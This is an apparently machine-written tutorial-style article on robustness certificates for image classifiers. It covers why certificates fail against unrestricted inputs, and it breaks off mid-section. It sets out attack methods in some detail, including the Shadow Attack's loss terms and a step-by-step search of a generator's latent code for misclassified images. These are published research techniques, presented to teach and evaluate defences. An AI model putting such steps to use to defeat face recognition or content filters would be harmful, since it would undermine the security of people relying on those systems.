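# Unrestricted adversarial inputs and the limits of robustness certificates

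## What a certificate covers and what an unrestricted input is

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. That distance is called the certified radius. Researchers developed certificates to defend against attackers who slightly alter a genuine input to cause a mistake. The proof does not cover inputs outside the radius, and an attacker who builds an input from scratch, for instance with an image generator, has no reason to stay inside it.

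A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the work on certificates uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, horses and cars. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The classifier is normally a neural network trained on 50,000 of these photographs and tested on the other 10,000. A clean input is one that comes from the ordinary process the system's designers had in mind, with no attacker involved. Its true label is the one given by careful human judges or by the rule that defines the task.

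*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, traces the subject to two groups working independently in the early 2010s. Biggio and colleagues evaded classifiers by computing a harmful change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter an image classifier's answer, and they called the altered image an adversarial example.

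Defining a "small" change requires a measure of distance between images, and two are common. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the 3,072 pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. An L2 limit of 1 allows one value to switch from black to white, or a thousand values to shift by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, allows every value to shift by 8 steps at once.

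Many early defences looked strong only because nobody had tried the right attack. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a handwritten 8. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, found no change of size 0.1 that fooled the network. Exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify the image as a 2. A certificate removes this doubt because it covers every input inside the radius, including those no known attack would find.

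### Two ways to compute a certificate

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one whose prediction for an input is guaranteed not to change within a certain radius of that input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tight form of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

1. Make many copies of x and add random noise to every number in every copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
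2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy and count the labels. The most frequent label is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. From the counts, work out a lower bound pA on the probability of the winning label and an upper bound pB on the probability of the runner-up.
4. Compute the radius, in L2 distance: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Since 99% of the area under the curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. No change to x with an L2 length below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

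The guarantee holds because moving x by some amount δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds largely overlap as long as δ is short compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues found that, among all base classifiers that give the winning label with probability pA at x, the one that loses the most probability after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, the winning label's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. In the worked example, a move of length 0.5 can lower the probability from 0.99 to about 0.91 at worst, and a move of length 1.16 can lower it to one half, where the answer can flip. The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works inside, so the method applies to networks of any size. The bound is also the best possible from these probabilities alone, because for any move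 longer than the certified radius, some base classifier with the same probabilities at x would make the smoothed classifier's answer change.

With σ = 0.5 and an input of 3,072 numbers, a typical noise vector has a length of about 28, some 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. Stability under random changes of that length guarantees stability only against deliberate changes within the certified radius.

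Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. If the votes are too evenly split, the procedure abstains, meaning that it declines to give a label. The sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the statistics support a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example. And it is slow: *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster substitute, puts the cost of certifying the 50,000 images of a standard ImageNet test at more than 1,500 hours of GPU time. (ImageNet is a much larger collection, with a thousand classes.)

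Interval bound propagation bounds how far each number inside the network can move if every number in the input may move by up to ε. At the first layer, each input value x becomes an interval from x − ε to x + ε. A unit that computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, must produce a value between −0.1 and 0.9. The calculation carries these intervals through the network layer by layer, which Gowal and colleagues compare to the computation needed to run the network twice. If the lowest possible score of the winning label still exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, the certificate holds for the whole L∞ ball of radius ε. The intervals are usually wider than the true ranges, so a stable network can still fail the check, and developers train networks to keep the intervals narrow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms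 in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best current methods of certified training still rely on interval bound propagation.

### Certified accuracy, and why a stable answer can be wrong

A certified classifier is usually summarized by its certified accuracy, the share of clean test inputs that it labels correctly and with a certificate at a stated radius. This share falls as the radius grows. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues. With σ = 0.25, their classifier labeled 75% of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 43% at radius 0.5 and 27% at radius 0.75. It was zero at radius 1.0, because the sampling ceiling for that σ is about 0.95. More noise raises the ceiling but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labeled only 65% of images correctly, but its certified accuracy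 at radius 0.75 was 32%. Later methods do better. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% at radius 0.75 and 85.4% accuracy on clean images.

Interval methods face the same trade-off. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues certified correct answers on about 32% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single pair of clean and certified accuracy figures can mislead, since most methods can trade one for the other. They argue that researchers should compare whole trade-off curves instead.

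All these are percentages of clean test images, whose true labels are known. A system in use does not know the true label of an input. It can compute a radius around that input, but Brau and colleagues are explicit that this radius shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about the input, it will also be wrong about everything within the radius.

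Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that would receive a different label, whether the certified input is clean or already altered by an attacker. They imagine a useless classifier that returns the same label everywhere, with probability 0.75. Smoothing would still certify its answer on every input, with a radius of about 0.34 at σ = 0.5. A security claim based on the radius needs a further assumption, which may be called the provenance premise, that every input reaching the classifier is a clean input changed by no more than the certified radius.

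### Perturbation-based and unrestricted inputs

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped that assumption and searched for failures among images that a generative model had created from scratch. A generative model learns from a collection of images to produce new ones. They gave a new definition of what they were looking for alongside the traditional one.

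Both definitions use an oracle, o, which represents human judgement and returns the true label of an image. It is defined only for images in a set O, which Song and colleagues take to be all images that look realistic to people. Let f be the classifier, T a set of test images and ε a small distance.

| Condition on the image x | Perturbation-based adversarial example | Unrestricted adversarial input |
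|---|---|---|
| x has a true label | required | required |
| the classifier's label for x differs from the true label | required | required |
| x lies within ε of some test image x′ | required | no condition |
| x′ has the same true label as x, and the classifier labels x′ correctly | required | no condition |

In symbols, the perturbation-based examples form the set

P = { x in O : for some x′ in T, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) },

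and the unrestricted ones form the set

U = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Every member of P belongs to U, because any x in P has a true label and satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), and these are the only conditions for membership in U. The converse is false if the classifier mislabels even one recognisable image that is far from every correctly classified test image, since that image is in U but not in P.

Suppose the classifier is certified to a radius of ε or more, in the same distance, at every test image it labels correctly. Then P is empty, because an x in P would need a different label from its neighbour x′, and the certificate at x′ rules that out. Outside the certified neighbourhoods, U may be as large as before, so a classifier with no errors under the traditional definition can still have any number under the wider one.

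U also includes ordinary mistakes, even on photographs that no attacker has touched. The smoothed classifier with 75% accuracy misclassifies about 2,500 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, and each of them meets the definition. Under the traditional definition, the true label comes from the original photograph, because a photograph of a horse still shows a horse after a tiny change. Without a limit on the size of the change, somebody has to look at the image and judge what it shows. Song and colleagues paid five workers to judge each image and took the majority vote.

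### Realistic images and patterned noise

Inputs far from every stored image come in two kinds, which the literature on attacks treats quite differently. One kind is the realistic generated image, which looks like the data but copies none of it. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) examines the generative adversarial network, a generative model that learns by trying to fool a second network trained to spot fakes. The paper reports that when such a model produced the same CIFAR-10 picture more than once, the closest training image was still quite different, so the model was not simply returning its training set. A person can name the object in a good picture of this kind, so the picture has a true label, and if the classifier gets that label wrong, the picture belongs to U.

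An unrecognisable input is a pattern that means nothing to a person. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used evolutionary search and gradient methods to produce such patterns, which the best networks of the day labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. For example, white static could be labelled a lion. The oracle assigns no true label to such a pattern, so it lies outside O and belongs to neither P nor U. Song and colleagues likewise distinguish their realistic images from what Nguyen and colleagues called fooling images.

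The correct response depends on which kind of input the classifier receives. It should abstain on static, where any label is an error. If it receives a realistic picture of a horse, it should answer "horse". Abstaining there is safer than giving a wrong answer, but it fails an honest user who submitted the picture. A defence that catches static may do nothing about a generated horse, so success with one is weak evidence about the other.

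### How much of the input space the certificates reach

The set of all possible CIFAR-10 inputs is a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1. Even under the generous assumption that a certificate holds throughout a ball of L2 radius 0.5 around each of the 50,000 training images, the balls fill at most about 10⁻⁴³⁸⁶ of the cube, and less if they overlap or stick out of it. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is π^(d/2) · r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial. For d = 3,072, the denominator is the factorial of 1,536, a number with 4,230 digits, so one ball of radius 0.5 has a volume of about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰.

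The small share of the cube's volume that the balls fill is weak evidence of how many realistic pictures they miss. Nearly every point in the cube is coloured static, and recognisable pictures also occupy a minute share of it. A set of balls could in principle cover every recognisable picture and still have a volume that rounds to zero. Whether a new, realistic picture would land inside a ball depends on the distances between pictures.

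Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, took 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed duplicates, and measured the L2 distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The distances ranged from 3.61 to 18.57, so even the closest pair was separated by more than seven times the radius of 0.5. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that every CIFAR-10 test image was at least 0.22 in L∞ distance from any training image of another class, which is about seven times the customary radius of 0.031.

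These are distances between classes, and images of the same class can be closer. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) counts about 800 test images, 8% of the test set, that nearly duplicate another image in the collection, with the same object in the same pose. Some new photographs may therefore fall inside a ball. But pixel distance is a poor guide to resemblance. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) shows that shifting a CIFAR-10 image one pixel down and one to the right, which a viewer would hardly notice, can produce a large L2 distance. A second photograph of the same ship, taken from a slightly different spot, may well lie outside the ball around the first.

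Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are well separated, some classifier is both accurate and stable, and they read their measurements as leaving room for larger radii than the customary ones. Larger balls might close some of the gaps, but the room is smaller than the distances between photographs suggest, because a deliberate change can blur an image's meaning long before it reaches another photograph. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), an altered CIFAR-10 ship at an L2 distance of 1.12 from the original could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still plainly a horse. The radius of 1.16 from the worked example falls between the two. Beyond roughly that radius, a certificate would start to force one label onto images that people would label differently, and 1.16 is less than a third of the shortest distance that Risse and colleagues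 found between images of different classes.

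## The premise that turns a certificate into a security claim

A certified accuracy of 95% guarantees that at least 95% of attacks fail, but only if inputs reach the classifier in a particular way. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) states the conditions as a theorem, and the proof shows where each one is used.

### From certified accuracy to a bound on attacks

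Let A be the certified accuracy at radius ε over all clean inputs that the system's ordinary process would produce. In the proof, we follow one input from its source to the classifier.

1. The ordinary process produces a clean input x. The attacker has no say in which one.
2. The attacker sees x and adds a change δ of length at most ε. The attacker may know everything about the classifier and may use any method to find δ.
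3. With probability A, the classifier labels x correctly and has a certificate there, so x + δ receives the same label as x.
4. The true label stays the same too, because the theorem assumes that a change of length ε never alters what a clean input shows. The classifier's answer on x + δ is therefore correct.
5. The attacker can succeed only on the remaining inputs, which make up a share 1 − A.

With A = 0.95, at most 5% of attacks succeed. Published classifiers fall well short of A = 0.95 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5, so by the same argument an attacker could succeed on up to 57% of images. The true rate may be lower, since an image without a certificate can still resist attack.

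Step 4 limits how large the radius can be. Its assumption is safe for changes that nobody would notice, but doubtful for a ship altered by an L2 distance of 1.12, which could already pass for a car at first glance.

Developers can't measure A over every clean input, so they estimate it from a test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the likely sampling error. With 10,000 test images, a measured value of 0.95 means the true value is at least about 0.938 at 95% confidence, if the test images come from the same source as the inputs the system will receive in use.

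The proof uses both parts of the provenance premise: the ordinary process selects the input (step 1), and the attacker can move that input only a limited distance (step 2). An attacker may be able to violate either part without violating the other.

### When a share of inputs breaks the premise

Suppose that a share q of all inputs breaks the premise, and that the other inputs are still typical draws from the ordinary process. The certificates place no limit on errors among the inputs that break it, so in the worst case the classifier gets all of them wrong. The bound on the overall error rate becomes

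(1 − q)(1 − A) + q.

For A = 0.95 and q = 0.01, this is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01, or 5.95%. An attacker who watches the inputs and replaces only those the classifier would get right could raise it to as much as (1 − A) + q, or 6%.

The rise from 5% to 5.95% is an average over everyone's inputs. Out of a million inputs, 10,000 break the premise, and the classifier may get all of them wrong. The owner of a face-recognition lock wants to know how often an intruder gets in, and for an intruder who can break the premise, the bound on that rate is 100%. Also, q depends on the traffic, not the classifier. An attacker with a script can send as many inputs as the system will accept, and if all the traffic comes from that attacker, q is 1. Cullen and colleagues describe an imbalance in effort, since the attacker needs only one example that works and the defender ideally has to stop them all.

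Average robustness is a poor guide to security even when every input is a genuine photograph. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, stress that robustness as researchers usually measure it is "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". They illustrate this with the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. If it errs on 5% of images, a random batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Many defences lower accuracy on clean images, which makes this attack easier.

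Gilmer and colleagues found people doing much the same thing for fun with "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The paper also cites earlier work on an artificial high-dimensional data set, where an attacker could reliably find errors even though the classifier erred on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

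Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, takes a somewhat different view in a separate passage. Goodfellow argues that for security, the frequency of errors matters less than how easy they are to find, whether they can be repeated, and whether they carry over to other models. Goodfellow also thinks it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always or never present, and suggests comparing classifiers across a range of attack frequencies. In the example given, one hardened model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers who make small changes were present at least 7.1% of the time. This comparison is a sensible way to choose a model when the harm from errors adds up, but it is less useful when an attacker needs only one error or can keep reusing an input that works.

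### Four levels of attacker freedom

The proof fails at different steps for different attackers, depending on how much of the input's path they control.

| What the attacker does | Example | What a certified accuracy of A still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a naturally drawn input slightly | Adds faint noise to a photograph that someone else happened to take | At most a share 1 − A of attacks succeed |
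| Chooses which natural input to change | Searches a collection for photographs that the classifier handles badly | No limit on the success rate, though correctly labelled inputs with a certificate stay safe |
| Stages a scene for a genuine sensor | Holds a printed picture or a mask in front of the camera | Nothing, unless the resulting photograph lies within the radius of a correctly labelled, certified one |
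| Writes the data outright | Uploads a file after setting every pixel | Nothing, with the same exception |

An attacker who chooses the starting image breaks step 1 but not step 2. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) describes this freedom as a game. The attacker receives a collection of natural images and submits N altered ones, each made from a different original and within a set distance of it. The score is the share of submitted images that receive the label the attacker wanted.

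Suppose the collection has 10,000 images and the certified accuracy is 95%, so 500 images lack a correct, certified label. If the attacker must alter all 10,000, the attacker's score cannot exceed 5%. If the attacker has to alter only 500, they can pick exactly the unprotected images, and the certificates do not rule out a score of 100%. A white-box attacker, who knows the classifier's architecture, weights and defences, can find those 500 by running the certification procedure. Sharad and colleagues observe that accuracy figures depend on test inputs coming from the same source as the training data, an assumption that is hard to justify in cybersecurity because the attacker produces the inputs.

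An attacker who stages a scene goes further, because the resulting photograph need not resemble anything the ordinary process would have produced. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it down. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. A driver can spray a number plate so that it overexposes in a camera's flash, and a thief can try to unlock a stolen phone with a model of the owner's face. The camera works properly in each case, but its optics and the lighting still restrict the attacker, who usually cannot set individual pixel values this way.

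Those restrictions don't apply when the attacker writes the data directly. The attacker can then submit any point in the input space, including a picture from an image generator, and may have no "starting image". Spammers were composing image attachments from scratch to get past filters long before the current research on adversarial examples, and malware writers control every byte of the files they send.

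Gilmer and colleagues have their own classification, with five categories. It sorts attackers mainly by the requirements on the finished input:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives a natural input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives a natural input and may change it in any way that keeps its content.
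- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may produce anything that looks real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may produce anything that carries a required content, such as an advertisement or a working piece of malware.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may produce anything at all.

Slight changes to a natural draw roughly correspond to indistinguishable perturbation, although pixel distance is a crude measure of what people notice. Content-preserving perturbation matches none of the four levels, because it exceeds the distance limit but still leaves the starting input to chance. People who illegally stream a boxing match do this when they crop the picture or film a television screen. They have to show that particular match, but their viewers will tolerate obvious changes.

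The three remaining categories let the attacker build an input from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits, such as having to work through a camera, as a separate matter that can apply to several categories. In the four levels, staging a scene is a level of its own because the defences differ. Checking the sensor's signature could expose data that an attacker wrote directly, but a photograph of a mask would pass the check.

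Gilmer and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018 and found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed a randomly drawn starting image and a limit on the size of the change. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and could not find a compelling one. Attackers might well prefer a subtle change, since it can go unnoticed for longer, but they could use an obvious one if that failed.

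They also tested whether robustness to small changes protects against larger ones, using the leading defence at the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attacks with L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit and a narrow border around it untouched, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassifications, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network. The network had been trained on attacks and had no certificate. A certificate for the same radius would not have covered the altered backgrounds either, because the changes were far too large.

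Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers can ignore a distance limit, but they defend robustness within that limit as a minimum requirement for using a classifier where security matters. An attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a classifier that fails against small changes is unsafe against that attacker too.

Their other argument is about what can be proved. "Looks the same to a person" has no formal definition, and a developer who used a second neural network to judge similarity would let an attacker try to fool both networks at once. Distance can be defined exactly, and some of the methods extend to other changes, such as rotations up to a fixed angle. These are good reasons to want certificates. They support the view that a secure classifier needs robustness to small changes, but a security claim has to show that this robustness is enough.

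### Certificates computed at run time

The bounds so far come from a test set that developers examine before releasing the classifier. A system can also certify each input as it arrives and abstain if the certified radius is below ε. The result then applies to that input instead of an average, which might seem to make the provenance premise unnecessary.

Mangal and colleagues prove for this arrangement too that if the classifier answers, the input is not an adversarial example. Let z be the input received. The certificate shows that everything within ε of z has the same label as z. The proof then uses the distance part of the premise, which is that the attacker can move an input by at most ε. The clean original x must therefore lie within ε of z and have the same label, so the attacker has not changed the label. Without the distance part, the certificate shows only that z has the same label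 as its neighbours, and x may not be one of them.

Where the distance limit holds, the run-time check ensures that the classifier can give a wrong answer only if it was already wrong about the clean original. For the classifier with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, this lowers the bound on wrong answers from 57% to 25%, the share of clean images that the classifier fails to label correctly.

The check can make the system refuse to answer. A certificate at the altered image has to cover points up to 0.5 away from it, and those can be up to 1.0 away from the original. To guarantee an answer after an attack, the clean image would need a certified radius of 1.0, and this classifier certifies no image that far. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful. The check also doesn't catch natural images that the classifier confidently gets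 wrong, and an attacker who can choose any image can find them.

Speed is another obstacle. Mangal and colleagues consider randomized smoothing too slow for checks at run time and recommend networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the network's outputs never change by more than L times the change in the input. Developers can compute L in advance, so the check takes little more computation than running the network. The check also depends on correct software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in one published certifier that let an attacker who chose a network's initial weights obtain certificates for unstable answers.

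Cullen and colleagues argue that if the distance limit may not hold, a certificate by itself gives no information about whether an input is an attack. The distance it bounds may be from a clean image to one that fools the classifier, from an attacked image to one given another wrong label, or from an attacked image to one given the right label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out in *Et Tu Certifications* that images that fool a classifier can also have certificates.

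Their useless classifier, which gives every input the same label, certifies clean photographs, attacked photographs and static alike. A certificate multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by the certification rate among attacked inputs divided by the rate among clean ones. For this classifier the ratio is 1, so a certificate leaves the odds of an attack unchanged.

A working classifier might do better. Attackers who make the smallest change that succeeds end up just across a label boundary, where certified radii are small, so a large radius could be a sign that an input is clean. Cullen and colleagues regard this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support. They answer the objection that some protection is better than none by arguing that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards. That worry is plausible, but they do not measure how often this happens. The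 rule of thumb is easier to test, because an attacker can deliberately search for images with large radii.

### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that seeks a wrong label and a large certified radius together. A standard attack looks for a change δ that increases the classifier's error while staying within a fixed distance. The Shadow Attack drops the fixed distance and uses penalties to keep the change inconspicuous. For a chosen wrong label ȳ, it searches for the δ that maximises

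−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ).

The loss L is small when the classifier confidently gives the label ȳ, and the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of the three penalties.

- C(δ) grows with the average change in each colour channel, which discourages large overall shifts.
- TV(δ), the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, which keeps the change smooth.
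- D(δ) grows when the changes to red, green and blue differ, so the attack mostly lightens or darkens parts of the image without altering their colour.

A smooth change can look mild and still be large in L2 distance. Darkening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, moves it an L2 distance of about 2.8, well beyond the sampling ceiling of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

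To get a large radius from a smoothed classifier, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. If almost all such copies receive the same wrong label, the certification procedure returns that label with a large radius. On CIFAR-10, the attack tried every wrong label and kept the best result.

On images for which the classifier did not abstain, the full version of the attack always found a wrong label. A restricted version, which had to make identical changes to all three colours, succeeded 98.5% of the time. Ghiasi and colleagues compared the mean certified radii of natural and attacked images:

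| Data set | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger radii on average than natural ones at every noise level. At σ = 0.5 the means were 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones, so relying on large radii would tend to favour the attacks. On ImageNet, the two means were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 attacked images averaged 0.38 and natural ones 0.61.

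A minimum radius might therefore catch some attacks on ImageNet, but a threshold that stopped most of them would probably also refuse many natural images. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviations were about 0.2 in both groups, nearly as large as the gap between the means. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues searched less thoroughly on ImageNet, trying only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each image. A fuller search might have found larger radii. Even with the limited search, one altered picture had a radius of 0.24, while the original had 0.13.

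Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates remain true. Every image within the stated radius of the altered image receives the same label, although that label is wrong. The attack moved the image further than the radius, so it does not contradict any theorem. But someone who relies on the system still has a problem, because neither the received image nor its certificate shows that the attack exceeded the distance limit.

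The experiment assumes a powerful attacker who can access the network's internals and set pixel values. It provides no evidence that the same smooth changes would still work after the image is printed and photographed.

### Certified detection within a budget

If the problem is that certificates do not distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones, a natural response is to certify the detection of attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to do this. Its detector works alongside a classifier and refuses suspicious inputs, which might then go to a human reviewer or trigger a second identity check.

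The method uses the margin, the gap between the classifier's highest score and its second highest. Write m(x) for the margin of a clean input x and m(z) for the margin of an attacked version z that receives a different label. To change the label, the attacker must first use up the margin in favour of the original label, and then build a new one in favour of the wrong label. In a network with Lipschitz constant L, an L2 change of length ‖δ‖ can shift the gap between two scores by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. Therefore

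m(x) + m(z) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

An attacker who can make only small changes to an input can reach a wrong label only with a small margin. The detector has no access to the clean margin m(x), but that margin cannot be negative. Refusing every input whose margin is at most √2 · L · ε therefore catches every wrong label that a change of length ε or less could cause, where ε is the largest change the defender has decided to guard against. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. An input with a margin of 1.2 passes, because no change of length 0.5 could have moved a clean input to a wrong label with a margin that large.

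The standard certified radius for such a network is the margin divided by √2 · L. The detector therefore rejects inputs whose certified radius is no larger than ε, which is essentially the run-time check of Mangal and colleagues. The detector depends on the distance limit in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on a CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 1, the detector caught every successful attack within the budget, as the proof guarantees. It also refused 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at ε = 0.3, 58.5% at ε = 0.5 and 95% at ε = 1.0, a rate that would make the system unusable for most purposes.

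Ordinary networks usually have no known Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues also offer two detectors that estimate a local value around each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, both detectors rejected every attack the team tried within the budget. The estimate was high enough for the formal guarantee to apply to 62% to 83% of those attacks, depending on the detector and the budget. Calculating that share requires the clean original, because the condition for the guarantee includes the original's margin and its distance from the attacked image. A system in use doesn't have the original, so it cannot check whether a particular input meets the condition.

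Here too, the detectors raised many false alarms, refusing about 93% of clean images at ε = 0.5. Training the network on attacks beforehand reduced this to about 30%. When an attacker knew about the detector and aimed for the largest possible wrong margin within the budget, no attacks got through on CIFAR-10 and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet.

These results all assume a change of length at most ε. Zhang and colleagues state this restriction and make no claim about attackers who exceed it. But their motivating examples are road signs, content moderation, and face or voice recognition, where attackers can often stage a scene or upload a file they made themselves.

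If an attacker ignores the limit, the inequality allows a much larger margin for the wrong label. With L = 1, a change of length 3 allows the two margins to add up to 4.2. If the clean margin was 1, the wrong label can have a margin as high as 3.2, more than four times the threshold of 0.71, and the detector would accept it. The inequality does not apply to an image that an attacker generates from scratch, because there is no clean original x and so no change δ to measure.

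## How attackers build inputs from scratch

The Shadow Attack needs a photograph to alter. Song and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that an attacker can instead search the output of an image generator for pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Later attacks use better generators and steer them differently, but they keep the same basic design, in which the generator keeps the picture realistic and the attacker uses a classifier's scores to find changes that make a mistake more likely.

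### Searching a generator for mistakes

The generator in this attack takes a label and a list of random numbers called the latent code. For handwritten digits, the label sets which digit to draw and the code determines everything else about its appearance. Song and colleagues trained the generator as a generative adversarial network with an auxiliary classifier, which learns to predict the class of real and generated images. They assumed that an attacker could collect plenty of data, so they trained the generator on both the training and test images.

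An attacker can then ask for a 3 and search for a version that the target classifier reads as an 8:

1. Draw a random code z⁰ and generate a 3 from it.
2. Compute a loss, a number that is low when the picture suits the attacker.
3. Adjust the code slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat a set number of times.
4. Keep the picture if the target classifier now answers "8". Otherwise start again from a new random code.

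The loss has three terms, L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the attacker chooses.

- L₀ = −log f(8 | picture) rewards fooling the target. Here f(8 | picture) is the probability that the target classifier gives to the wrong label. As that probability rises from 1% to 90%, L₀ falls from 4.6 to 0.1.
- L₁ keeps the code near its random starting point. Each number in the code may move freely by up to ε, and the penalty is the average of any movement beyond that. With ε = 0.1, a number that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9 contributes 0.3. Without this term, the search might keep arriving at the same picture for each class.
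- L₂ = −log c(3 | picture) rewards pictures that the auxiliary classifier c still recognises as a 3. Song and colleagues hoped that c and the target would make different mistakes, so that c's agreement would count as evidence that the picture had kept its label.

The paper's appendix lists λ₂ = 0 for every attack on the MNIST digits, so those searches did not use the auxiliary classifier and relied only on the generator and the penalty L₁ to preserve the label. Song and colleagues did use L₂ on photographs of house numbers and celebrity faces.

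Song and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the generated image usually keeps its intended label. A generator turns a short code into many pixel values, while a classifier turns many pixel values into a few scores. For random linear maps, they prove an upper limit on the average change per output, and this limit grows with the number of inputs. By this reasoning, a small shift in the code should change each pixel only a little, but small changes across hundreds of pixels can add up to a large change in a score. The classifier is then more likely to make a mistake than the generator. The proof does not cover real networks, and they acknowledge that applying it to real networks takes strong assumptions.

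### What the human judges confirmed

An image generated from scratch has no labeled original to determine its correct label. If the generator is meant to draw a 3 but produces something closer to an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" is right, and the attack has failed even though its loss is low. Only a person can determine whether the generator or the classifier made the mistake.

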